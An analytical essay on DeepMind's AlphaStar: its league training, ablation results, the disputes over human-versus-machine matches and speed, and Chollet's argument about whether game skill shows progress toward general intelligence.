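| 50% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 26% |

An agent that wins often on average can still have one serious weakness that a human opponent can find and exploit repeatedly. With f<sub>hard</sub>, the agent keeps playing the opponents that beat it, even if few others in the league play that way.

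The league had twelve agents in training, with different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each race, try to beat everyone. These are the agents DeepMind entered on Battle.net. They play 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% are against old exploiters and past main agents that they can no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters try only to beat the current main agents. If one discovers that a main agent can't handle a particular early attack, it can practise that attack and ignore everything else. When an exploiter is winning fewer than 20% of its games, it trains against older versions of the main agents until it improves.
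- Six league exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. The main exploiters don't target them, so their own strategies can be fragile.

All three types of agent save frozen copies of themselves as future opponents. A main agent saves one every two billion steps, and an exploiter saves one when it wins more than 70% of its games against its targets or reaches its time limit. After saving a copy, a main exploiter resets to the imitation agent and looks for another weakness. A league exploiter resets a quarter of the time. By the end of training, the league had almost 900 players.

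### Training time and hardware

DeepMind trained each of the twelve agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning, or about 16,900 chip-days for the whole league. Each agent also needed 16,000 games of StarCraft II running at once, which took the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each. Playing takes much less computing power than training. The network has 139 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but it needs only 55 million during a match and runs on one high-end consumer graphics card.

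The January version was smaller and differed in several other ways, according to the two announcements by DeepMind.

| | January 2019 version | October 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, with one network for each |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View in the main matches | All visible parts of the map at once | A camera-like view |
| Starting point of the league | Agents from earlier experiments | Imitation agents only |
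| Goals of training partners | Individual goals, such as beating a certain rival or building more of a certain unit | Three fixed roles |
| Training time | 14 days | 44 days |
| Chips for each agent | 16 TPUs | 32 TPUs |

Even careful accounts mix up the two versions of AlphaStar. *AI and Wargaming* describes the agent that reached Grandmaster level but gives the training time and hardware of the January version, 14 days and 16 TPUs.

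### What happens without human games

Vinyals and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered by leaving some of them out. These experiments, called ablations, used a simpler set-up with one map, only Protoss, and at most ten billion training steps. That many steps would take just over two days at the paper's processing speed of 50,000 steps a second. The ratings below come from matches against a set of test agents, on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0, the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418, and its elite opponent scores 603.

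| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

Trained without human games, the agent rated far below the very easy opponent. Under the paper's rating formula, it would have beaten the bot that does nothing only about 59% of the time. Starting from the imitation agent and adding reinforcement learning without a penalty for departing from human play raised the rating by just 84 points over imitation alone. Applying that penalty throughout training added another 380.

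The experiment doesn't rule out reinforcement learning from scratch in StarCraft II, since two days is a small part of the full training time and an agent that knows nothing may need much longer to get started. But the results are consistent with DeepMind's view that its agents needed prior knowledge. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, a critical paper based on a small reproduction of the system, Liu (2021) contrasts this with Go, where the original AlphaGo first learned from human games but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without them. AlphaStar had no such successor in 2019, and it used human games in more ways than the original AlphaGo did.

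Other experiments compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version (average over training) |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Harder past versions more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play did better than the rock-paper-scissors example would suggest. It produced an agent almost as strong as the best one, but that agent tended to lose to some earlier version of itself. In StarCraft II, an agent can improve its general skills, such as running an economy, while cycling through the same strategies. Adding past versions as opponents fixed most of the forgetting without making the agent weaker.

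Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The league as a whole also became much harder to exploit. Its score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62% on a measure that matches the best mix of players from one league against the best mix from another.

For *TStarBot-X* (2020), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent built their own version of AlphaStar's league and compared it with one that used a different scheme for exploiters. After a week of training, the new scheme had produced stronger and more robust main agents, and its exploiters used a wider variety of units and buildings. DeepMind's mix of exploiters was therefore probably not the best, though the general idea also worked for another team. Because the test was still on StarCraft II, it doesn't show whether a league would help with other problems.

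### How much was specific to StarCraft

The scientific paper's section on generality makes more careful claims than the announcements. It says that the parts of the network suit any task whose inputs combine images, lists and sets, and that the reinforcement learning algorithm works in any environment made for such algorithms. It also says that choosing an action piece by piece would work wherever actions take the form of functions with arguments, as in much ordinary software, and that the league applies to any multiplayer setting.

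The paper also names two limits. Imitation requires many human demonstrations, and somebody who knew StarCraft had to decide what to put in z. Other systems could use something like z, but an agent that drives a car, for example, has no build order, so its designers would have to think of some other summary.

Liu thinks the paper still understates how much DeepMind adapted the problem to suit its agent. In the more human-like interface of 2017, an agent had to select units on the screen before giving them an order, whereas AlphaStar picks them directly from a list. Liu compared the two interfaces using a small exercise about building up an economy at the start of a game. An order could take three successive actions in the human-like interface, with about 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible combinations, but took one action in AlphaStar's, with about 17 million possibilities. Liu's agent learned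 quickly with AlphaStar's interface and made no visible progress with the human-like one.

This small experiment suggests that part of the progress between 2017 and 2019 came from making the problem easier. It used far less computing power than DeepMind had, so it doesn't show that AlphaStar would have failed with the older interface. How much the change of interface matters for generality depends on the next task. A program that manages a warehouse might well receive a list of every item and its location, but a household robot would have to work out from its cameras what objects are in the room.

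Liu also found some StarCraft knowledge in AlphaStar that the paper doesn't discuss. The agent uses a table of the action types available to each unit type. DeepMind's public tools don't supply one, so someone must have written it by hand. This seems minor compared with the interface, because the table only keeps the agent from trying orders that the game would reject anyway.

The best-known outside judgement is from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) wrote that it had taken “a fair amount of problem-specific effort” for machines to match some professional StarCraft players, and that “general-purpose methods are not quite ready for StarCraft”. His source is a news report on the January 2019 announcement. The book came out shortly before the scientific paper, so he was not responding to the version that reached Grandmaster level. He doesn't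 say which parts of the system he had in mind.

By October, DeepMind had removed some of what he might have objected to. The January league grew out of agents from earlier experiments, and some of its members had StarCraft-specific goals, such as building more of a particular unit. The October league started from agents trained to imitate human players and ran automatically, and the same procedure worked for all three races. But the agents still used z and needed human games.

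Russell's standard for generality is also very demanding. He calls an algorithm general if there is a mathematical proof that it gives good results across a whole class of problems, and if it works in practice without modifications for each one. AlphaStar doesn't meet this standard, because there is no such proof for the full system and z is exactly the kind of modification he means. DeepMind used "general-purpose" for techniques such as self-play and imitation learning, which researchers can adapt to many problems. Russell and DeepMind could both be right, since they use "general" in different senses.

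His more useful test for whether work on a narrow problem helps with general AI is whether the researchers wrote down what an intelligent person would do or gave the machine a way to work it out. He thinks AlphaGo passed, because DeepMind improved general methods of search and learning and wrote little code specific to Go. AlphaStar largely passes too. Most earlier StarCraft bots relied on hand-written rules for when to attack or what to build, but AlphaStar's designers didn't write such rules. According to Vinyals and colleagues, even OpenAI Five, a contemporary system that beat professionals at the team game Dota 2, had hand-written code for some parts of the game.

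The ablations give a rough idea of how much the StarCraft-specific parts contributed. Adding z, the most obviously tailored ingredient, raised the rating by 140 points, while adding the penalty, which could be used with recorded human behaviour of any kind, raised it by 380. So the methods were mostly general, but they needed a large collection of expert play, a structured description of the world, and a simulator that could run thousands of games at once. StarCraft II provided all three. Self-driving cars are one of the applications DeepMind mentioned. Plenty of recorded human driving could be collected for them, but training them the way AlphaStar was trained would also require a simulator realistic enough for the cars to make their millions of mistakes there instead of on the road.

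## What AlphaStar's match results measure

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against people in December 2018, January 2019 and the summer of 2019, under conditions that got stricter each time. What a match measures depends on the opponent, the rules and how the machine connects to the game.

| Opponent | AlphaStar's result | Races | Maps | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLO, December 2018 | Won 5–0 | Protoss against Protoss | One | All visible parts of the map |
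| MaNa, December 2018 | Won 5–0 | Protoss against Protoss | One | All visible parts of the map |
| MaNa, January 2019 | Lost 0–1 | Protoss against Protoss | One | Camera |
| Anonymous players, 2019 | Won 61 of 90 | All three | Four | Camera |

### Ten wins and a defeat

Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, specialises in Zerg. This version of AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, so he had to use a race that wasn't his own, although DeepMind put his Protoss play at Grandmaster level. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar faced a better test in Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who does specialise in Protoss. DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, found that he seemed to have come 13th in that year's world championship circuit.

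A 5–0 score suggests that the winner is the better player, but not by how much. If two players are equally good, the chance that a particular one wins five games in a row is one in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation for one such score and even less likely for two. But a player who wins 70% of games against an opponent will also win five in a row about one time in six, so the score can't distinguish that player from one who would win 95%.

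The two professionals also faced a different agent in each of their eleven games, ten in December and one in January, as Korzekwa (2019) explained in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a study of the match recordings for the research group AI Impacts. In an ordinary series, a player who loses the first game has learned something about the opponent's habits, but MaNa's next opponent was always a different agent. His five defeats are evidence about a group of agents, but they provide little evidence of how well any one of them would have played against him once he knew its habits.

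On 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced these wins, MaNa played a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. He exploited a blunder in how it managed its army and won.

Korzekwa considered three explanations. The camera may have made the game too hard for the agent, the agent may have needed more training, or AlphaStar may have had such flaws all along and MaNa needed a sixth game to find one. He leaned toward the first two. The agent had trained for about half as long as those that beat MaNa in December, and agents with that little training had lost 94% of their games against the December ones. But he couldn't dismiss the third explanation, and if it is right, AlphaStar won its ten games partly because the humans had so little time to find its flaws.

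DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, rather than its click rate, reaction time or view of the map. On its internal leaderboard, the camera agent was almost as strong as one that saw everything, and both were rated above 7,000, higher than DeepMind's estimates for TLO and MaNa. But an internal leaderboard was weak support for that conclusion, and the camera agent had just lost its only public game. Vinyals and colleagues later found that using a camera did make agents weaker. Agents trained only to imitate people won 87% of games against the built-in elite opponent when they used a camera and 96% when they didn't.

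### The dispute over speed

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. Speed helps because a fast enough player can control every soldier separately, for example by pulling each one out of a fight just before it dies. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in the December matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, so it looked like the slowest of the three.

An average can obscure short bursts of fast play, though. An agent that takes 100 actions a minute for nine minutes and 1,000 in the tenth averages only 190 a minute. If the decisive battle takes place in that tenth minute, the average is nearly irrelevant.

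Five days after its announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while the player holds a key down, and because of how he had set up his keys for grouping units. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

Korzekwa's analysis of the recordings shows why the bursts mattered. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average (180 APM against 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But MaNa reached his peak early on by flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building, which accomplished almost nothing, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. When Korzekwa, who is not a fast player, added pointless commands to a game of his own, his APM rose from 50 to 130 and he did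 about as well as before.

He then compared AlphaStar with professionals in 15 recorded tournament games, averaging over five seconds at a time.

| | Peak APM over five seconds |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat | Often 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat | Mostly 200–350 |
| Fastest human combat he was confident about | No higher than 400–450 |
| AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 |

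In combat, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute over a five-second period on 14 occasions. Its commands were perfectly accurate because it gave them as coordinates and unit identifiers, while a person has to hit a small moving target with a mouse. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics supposed. He had judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software's timing of events could be off by a few seconds.

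Other estimates were higher. According to *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a forum post about an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time, while the fastest human can't sustain 500 for more than a second or two. The claim about humans seems wrong, since Korzekwa found that the champion Serral played at 600 APM for ten seconds. But about a third of Serral's commands came from repeating one key, so the disagreement may be partly about which actions should count.

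The same post has a good argument on DeepMind's side: earlier StarCraft programs had no speed limit and were still far below professional level. So speed alone wasn't enough to beat a professional. AlphaStar needed competent strategy to reach battles that its speed could win, and we can't tell from the December matches how much speed and strategy each contributed.

### Slower agents on the public server

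DeepMind next tested AlphaStar on the European server of Battle.net, where players climb a ranking, or ladder, by beating others of similar strength. Players could opt in to the experiment but were not supposed to know when they were playing AlphaStar. DeepMind restricted it to a camera-like view and to 22 actions in any five seconds.

The limit of 22 agent actions every five seconds works out to 264 a minute, but the game counts actions differently. One agent action can include selecting some units, choosing what they should do and picking a target, and DeepMind noted that the game may count this as three actions. The ceiling is therefore 3 × 264 = 792 actions per minute (APM), far above what Korzekwa's professionals managed in combat. The agent also doesn't have to spread its actions evenly, so it could use all 22 in one second and then wait for four.

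AlphaStar's actual use of this allowance is more reassuring. Vinyals and colleagues reported effective actions per minute as measured by the game, which is supposed to leave out redundant commands. Depending on the race, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 and people averaged 165 to 205. At the 99.9th percentile, which captures the fastest moments, AlphaStar reached 487 to 655 and people reached 671 to 1,259. AlphaStar's highest reading, 823, was slightly above the theoretical ceiling, perhaps because the game measures over less than five seconds. The highest human reading was 4,166, presumably because the player was holding down a key.

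AlphaStar acted about as often as its opponents on average and had lower peaks. These figures don't separate combat from the rest of the game, so its peaks may still have been more useful.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much speed the agents needed by varying the limit on how fast they could act. They used the same simplified set-up as in their other ablations, and rated the resulting agents on the scale where the built-in elite opponent scores 603.

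| Speed limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on actions per minute made almost no difference. Even at a tenth of the limit, about 26 agent actions a minute, the agent was far better than the elite opponent. Allowing more actions made the agents worse, possibly because they spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. These results are the best evidence that the later AlphaStar didn't depend on fast clicking. Their main weakness is that the ratings come from games against other programs, and speed might help more against people, who can't keep up.

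AlphaStar still had some physical advantages over human players. It never misclicked, it could select any set of units directly, and it could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues thought it made little use of these abilities because it had learned from human games. But Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed actions in the recordings that would be very hard or impossible for a human. They had become suspicious because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

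This happened after 50 of a planned 60 games for each race, in a trial of agents that had trained for 27 days. DeepMind stopped the trial while the agents' ratings were still rising, then tested the fully trained agents on several accounts to make them harder to identify.

### What 18 wins in 30 games can establish

Each of the three final agents played 30 games. The last column below is a rough calculation based on the about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

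| AlphaStar's race | Wins | Rating | Ranked players below it | Players above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | About 60 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | About 130 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | About 220 |

DeepMind's announced figure of 99.8% summarises all three agents. Grandmaster, the top league, is limited to 200 players in each region, so the Zerg agent was somewhere around its lower cutoff.

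Eighteen wins in 30 games is not much to go on. Someone who tosses a fair coin 30 times will get at least 18 heads about 18% of the time. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true win rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here, p is the observed win rate (0.6), n is the number of games (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives an interval of 42% to 75%, so the Terran and Zerg agents could have been anywhere from slightly weaker to much stronger than their human opponents. For the Protoss agent, the interval is 66% to 93%.

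A win rate is also hard to interpret on a ladder. Battle.net pairs people with opponents of similar strength, so a settled beginner and a settled expert both win about half their games. The rating is more informative because it takes account of who the opponents were. In the model that Blizzard supplied and Vinyals and colleagues used, the chance that player A beats player B is approximately

P(A beats B) = Φ((r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) / 568)

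where r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are their ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50%. A lead of 144 points gives a 60% chance of winning. The Terran and Zerg agents had identical records, but their ratings are 213 points apart because the Terran agent faced stronger opponents, with ratings of very roughly 5,900 on average instead of 5,700.

Ratings account for the strength of the opponents, but an estimate from 30 games is still imprecise. The same formula converts the interval of 42% to 75% into a margin of about 250 points either way, so the order of the Terran and Zerg agents is uncertain. Ratings against particular races are even less certain because they come from fewer games. The Zerg agent's estimated rating was 6,500 against other Zerg players, from six games, and 5,531 against Terran players, from ten games.

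AlphaStar's place among all players is much more certain, because very few people have ratings close to these. Even a rating of 5,531 is above 99.5% of ranked players. The ladder test therefore shows that AlphaStar was far better than nearly everyone who plays StarCraft II, but not how it compared with the best few dozen players.

To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to the 200 most recent games of TLO, a professional player, and got 6,334, almost exactly the rating Battle.net reported. By the formula, he would have been expected to win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent, 69% against the Terran agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. The 54% is too close to even to show that he was better than the Protoss agent. He had lost 5–0 in December, when he played his weaker race against agents with fewer restrictions, but these figures suggest he was at least level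 with the version AlphaStar is best known for.

The Protoss agent's rating was also more than 700 points below the 7,000 that DeepMind had estimated for its agents in January. The two versions differed in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap, but it is a reason to trust results against people more than internal estimates.

Opponents on the ladder didn't know whom they were playing, so the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would cope with someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses, as professionals do when they prepare for each other. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged this important limitation.

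### How good the experts thought it was

TLO found the restricted version fair to play against. He said that its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. He had advised DeepMind on the restrictions and is an author of the scientific paper, so his opinion was not independent. Another professional, Diego Schwimer, who plays as Kelazhur, said AlphaStar had the speed of the best professionals and a style entirely its own. MaNa thought the limits made the games compelling but could “still spot some of the system's weaknesses”.

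David Churchill, a computer scientist who has run a StarCraft tournament for AI programs for years, reviewed the paper before publication. He told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program to date, but that it was not close to world champion level and the game was “nowhere near being ‘solved’”. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, he compared the professionals it had beaten to benchwarmers in the NBA. He was most impressed that it could handle the game as a whole, when earlier programs had mastered only one or two parts of it.

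Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, called AlphaStar essentially superhuman. That description is hard to reconcile with the ratings unless "superhuman" means better than almost all humans. DeepMind considered the benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete, although AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player.

AlphaStar did play in public again after the published research. A 2020 thesis by DeepMind's David Choi, one of the paper's lead authors, lists matches at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, as an additional evaluation. According to a comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:AlphaStar (software)* page, Beastyqt, a good player but not one of the world's best, beat AlphaStar 7–3 at the 2019 convention under some restrictions. That result would fit Churchill's view, but a talk-page comment is weak evidence.

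### Whether any match could be fair

DeepMind responded to complaints about fairness by adding restrictions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues that no set of restrictions could make a contest between a human and a machine completely fair, and identifies seven ways the two can differ. The right-hand column applies these to AlphaStar on the ladder.

| Kind of fairness | What would have to be equal | AlphaStar's situation |
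|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | A list of units instead of a picture |
| Output | How each side acts | Exact orders, without a mouse |
| Experience | Time spent playing | More games than anyone could play in a lifetime |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have worked out | Trained on 971,000 human games |
| Compute | Processing power | Large for training, modest in a match |
| Psychological | Nerves, mood and fatigue | None |
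| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | None |

Most of these differences favour the machine, but people have the advantage of common sense and don't have to learn from scratch that fire is dangerous. In contests between humans, rules usually regulate only input and output, such as by banning certain drugs. Nobody objects if a chess player has studied more or stays calmer, because that counts as skill, but people tend to call the same advantages unfair when a machine has them.

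Canaan and colleagues show that attempts to make a match between a human and a program fair soon become absurd. If the program can try out moves internally, perhaps its human opponent should get a spare board, then a book of openings, and eventually a copy of the program, so that the program is playing itself. Alternatively, one could ban whatever the program does that seems like mere calculation, but everything it does can be described that way. They conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history, could compete completely fairly. They also conclude that success in a single game can't establish human-level intelligence, though that would be true even if the match were perfectly fair.

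An unequal comparison can still be informative if it is clear whom the differences favour. If a machine wins with fewer and slower actions than its opponent, speed can't be the reason. Korzekwa suggested a limit of this kind. The lowest combat peak he found for a winning professional was 215 APM, so a machine that won at that speed would have to be winning in some other way. DeepMind's cap was looser, but its experiments with slower agents also suggest that an agent can win without superior speed.

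Which differences matter also depends on the purpose of the test. Canaan and colleagues point out that acting very fast on a lot of information may be unfair in a game but extremely desirable in practical work. Someone automating a task has no reason to slow the machine down. Limits on its speed and information matter if the goal is to find out whether it makes better decisions than a person, which is closer to what people mean when they treat winning a game as a sign of progress toward general intelligence.

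Even if Canaan and colleagues are right, AlphaStar's results show that a program can play the whole of a very complicated game better than nearly all its human players. Korzekwa thought this meant either that AI can plan far ahead, balance competing priorities and develop tactics that work, or that StarCraft II doesn't require those abilities, at least not at a high level, even though it seemed to. More matches wouldn't settle which is true, because both are compatible with the same scores.

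## Whether skill at one task is progress toward general ability

A machine can win at chess by shortcuts that bypass the planning and evaluation people use, and the same may be true of StarCraft II. In 1973, the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess seemed to require, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, suggesting that anyone who built a chess champion would have to build those abilities first. Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching through possible moves, and researchers found that they had learned very little about human thought. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, retells this history in *On the Measure of Intelligence* because he thinks work on complex video games repeats the pattern.

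Chollet's objection would apply to AlphaStar even if its matches had been perfectly fair. The same is true of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's older objection that an early success is not necessarily a step toward general intelligence.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill at a task through built-in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or through training data. He illustrates the use of data with a program that is little more than a table of situations and the right action for each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action listed there. Such a program hardly generalises, but with enough entries it could master any task that supplies unlimited examples, including any video game.

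In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also work for many other tasks. Chollet thinks it is a mistake to apply this inference to machines. He thinks the same mistake explains why people stop calling a machine intelligent once they see how it works. In his view, the intelligence was in the engineers who solved the problem, and their program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

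Chollet says that DeepMind, with Go and StarCraft, and OpenAI, with Dota 2, publicly claimed progress toward general AI, though their matches measured only skill. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play but could use only 16 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters. As far as Chollet knew in 2019, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had no applications outside board games. He concludes that beating people at a task by using unlimited data or built-in knowledge "does not bring us any closer to broad AI or general AI".

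Chollet's conclusion goes further than his argument supports. If developers can produce skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge, a win doesn't show that the learner is intelligent, but they could still have found a useful method while working toward it. Chollet denies this, saying that such work teaches nothing about how to achieve flexibility. His evidence is mostly the history of chess and the lack of other applications by 2019, only three years after AlphaGo's best-known win.

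### A definition based on efficiency

Chollet turns his definition of intelligence, as efficiency at acquiring new skills, into a formula. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. The terms mean the following:

- Skill is how well the system performs once it has finished learning.
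- Generalisation difficulty is how much a good solution differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training, after allowing for what the developers built in. It lies between 0 and 1.
- Priors are the share of a solution that the system contained before it started to learn.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it received while learning.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label points on a line as true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The test point, −0.1, is also true, so this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. If the simple rule had also worked on the test point, the task would have had no generalisation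 difficulty and would have added nothing to the system's score.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how three systems with the same skill can get very different scores.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Program written by an expert | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

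Experience can exceed 1 because the formula counts a piece of information again each time the system fails to absorb it. The expert's program scores zero because it contained the whole solution from the start.

The full formula, like Legg and Hutter's measure, depends on the lengths of shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a commentary on *On the Measure of Intelligence*, written as a dialogue. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably accept this doubt, since he offered his definition as a useful guide for research and said that others might be equally valid.

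The definition separates the system that learns from the program it produces. By this definition, the network that played on Battle.net had skill but no intelligence, because it was no longer learning. Any intelligence would belong to DeepMind's training procedure and would depend on how much practice that procedure needed to produce the network.

### How much AlphaStar practised

In the January 2019 version, each agent experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft II, or about 1.75 million hours. That is up to 175 times as much practice as a professional would have after 10,000 hours, a round number used for illustration, which takes about four years at eight hours a day, six days a week. A professional who had practised three times as long would still have only about a sixtieth of the agent's maximum.

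The October version probably needed more. Each of its agents trained for 44 days with 16,000 games running at once, or about 1,900 years of play if the games ran at normal speed. Before that, it learned from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play if each lasted ten minutes.

These ratios don't measure how much less intelligent the training procedure is than a person. Chollet measures experience by relevant information rather than hours, so an agent that has learned everything there is to learn from a type of battle gains no more experience by fighting it again. A proper comparison would also have to account for what each learner knew at the start.

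Still, the difference in the amount of practice would matter a great deal if the game changed. TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar*, a critical article about the October results, says that anyone who plays StarCraft II moderately well soon feels comfortable in similar games, such as Warcraft or Command & Conquer, whereas AlphaStar would need millions of new matches. The article reports no experiment, but its claim fits DeepMind's admission that AlphaStar could not play another game without training from scratch.

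Two years before Chollet's paper, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook (2017) had also called for machines to be judged by this kind of efficiency. In *CommAI*, they wanted to test whether a machine could master a continuous flow of new tasks, and how little data it needed for each. They considered games such as Go and StarCraft “at the same time too simple and too complex” for this purpose: too simple because researchers ended up working on strategies for one game, and too complex because the computing power and specialised knowledge required kept other researchers out. They proposed tiny exercises instead. In one, the machine reads a description such as “AB or CD” and decides whether a string of letters fits it. The descriptions keep changing, so the machine has to learn how to read them and can't rely on remembered answers.

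### Whether the league covered the game too well

In an online discussion of AlphaStar, one commenter applied Chollet's argument to the league. The commenter began with Chollet's earlier remark that nobody would learn anything from a StarCraft program's results against top players, because a win would mean it had trained on enough data, and after a loss its developers would train it on ten times as many games. The commenter suspected that the league was mainly a clever way to obtain data that ordinary self-play would miss. With enough varied training partners, almost anything a human opponent tries will resemble something the agent has seen before, so its wins are little evidence of how it would handle real novelty.

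The league can't literally have covered the whole game. Two hundred years of play contain about six billion seconds, and DeepMind counted 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at a single step. Practically every battle is new in its details, so the agent has to generalise just to play. But another participant in the discussion noted that the agent never explores most of those possibilities, such as placing random buildings in odd spots. It only needs to cover the situations that arise in reasonably sensible play.

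The agent still has to handle new examples of a familiar kind, which Chollet calls local generalisation. He distinguishes this from broad generalisation, the ability to handle situations that the developers could not have foreseen. A household robot would need broad generalisation to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

DeepMind's ablations seem to support the commenter. Adding exploiters to the league widened the range of opponents without changing the learning algorithm, and this made the league much harder to exploit. The league still matters, because a method that automatically finds the situations a system should practise could be valuable wherever people try to make the system fail. But the system can only practise those situations if a simulator can generate them without much computation.

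### In defence of an expensive learner

The comparison with a professional player leaves out most of the player's experience. Some of it is inherited through evolution. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode “a billion years of experience about the nature of the world”. The player also has experience from growing up. If we add 20 years of it, at sixteen waking hours a day, the player's total rises to about 127,000 hours, and the ratio of the agent's experience to the player's falls from 175 to about 14.

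Chollet accepts that people start with a lot of innate knowledge. He draws on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that says infants have innate expectations about objects, the goals of other agents, small numbers, and space. StarCraft II involves all of these. A beginner can see that an army is heading for the base and probably intends to attack it, while AlphaStar had to learn what such movements mean.

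So human priors explain part of the gap. But Chollet also argues that evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time, which excludes StarCraft. The prior knowledge people bring to the game helps them just as much with cooking or driving, whereas the agent spent all of its 200 years on StarCraft II. If this knowledge is why people learn new games quickly, researchers who want general ability might do better to give a machine such knowledge than more practice at one game.

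Another defence is that a system able to do the full range of cognitive tasks would be an AGI even if it needed a great deal of practice to learn each one. That practice might not take long, because computers can play many games at once. The January agents accumulated their 200 years in 14 days, while the professional's 10,000 hours would take about 417 days without a break, or about 30 times as long. Chollet himself says that one could also measure efficiency in time, computing power, energy and risk.

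However, practice on this scale is available only for some tasks. Chollet cites a report that 30 million examples were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive by ordinary supervised training. Other tasks, such as calming a particular customer or finding the fault in an unfamiliar machine, come up only once, so a system that needs thousands of attempts can't do them. Inefficient learning therefore limits the range of tasks a system can learn, as well as making training for each one more expensive.

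Defenders can also point out that many technologies start out inefficient and improve, so the first program to reach Grandmaster level may be a poor guide to how efficient later ones can be. Chollet's argument does not rule this out. But the progress would then lie in needing less practice, and AlphaStar's rank is no evidence that later systems will need less. Better evidence would be a series of systems that reach the same level with less and less practice, preferably on games their developers had not prepared for.

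### The first-step fallacy

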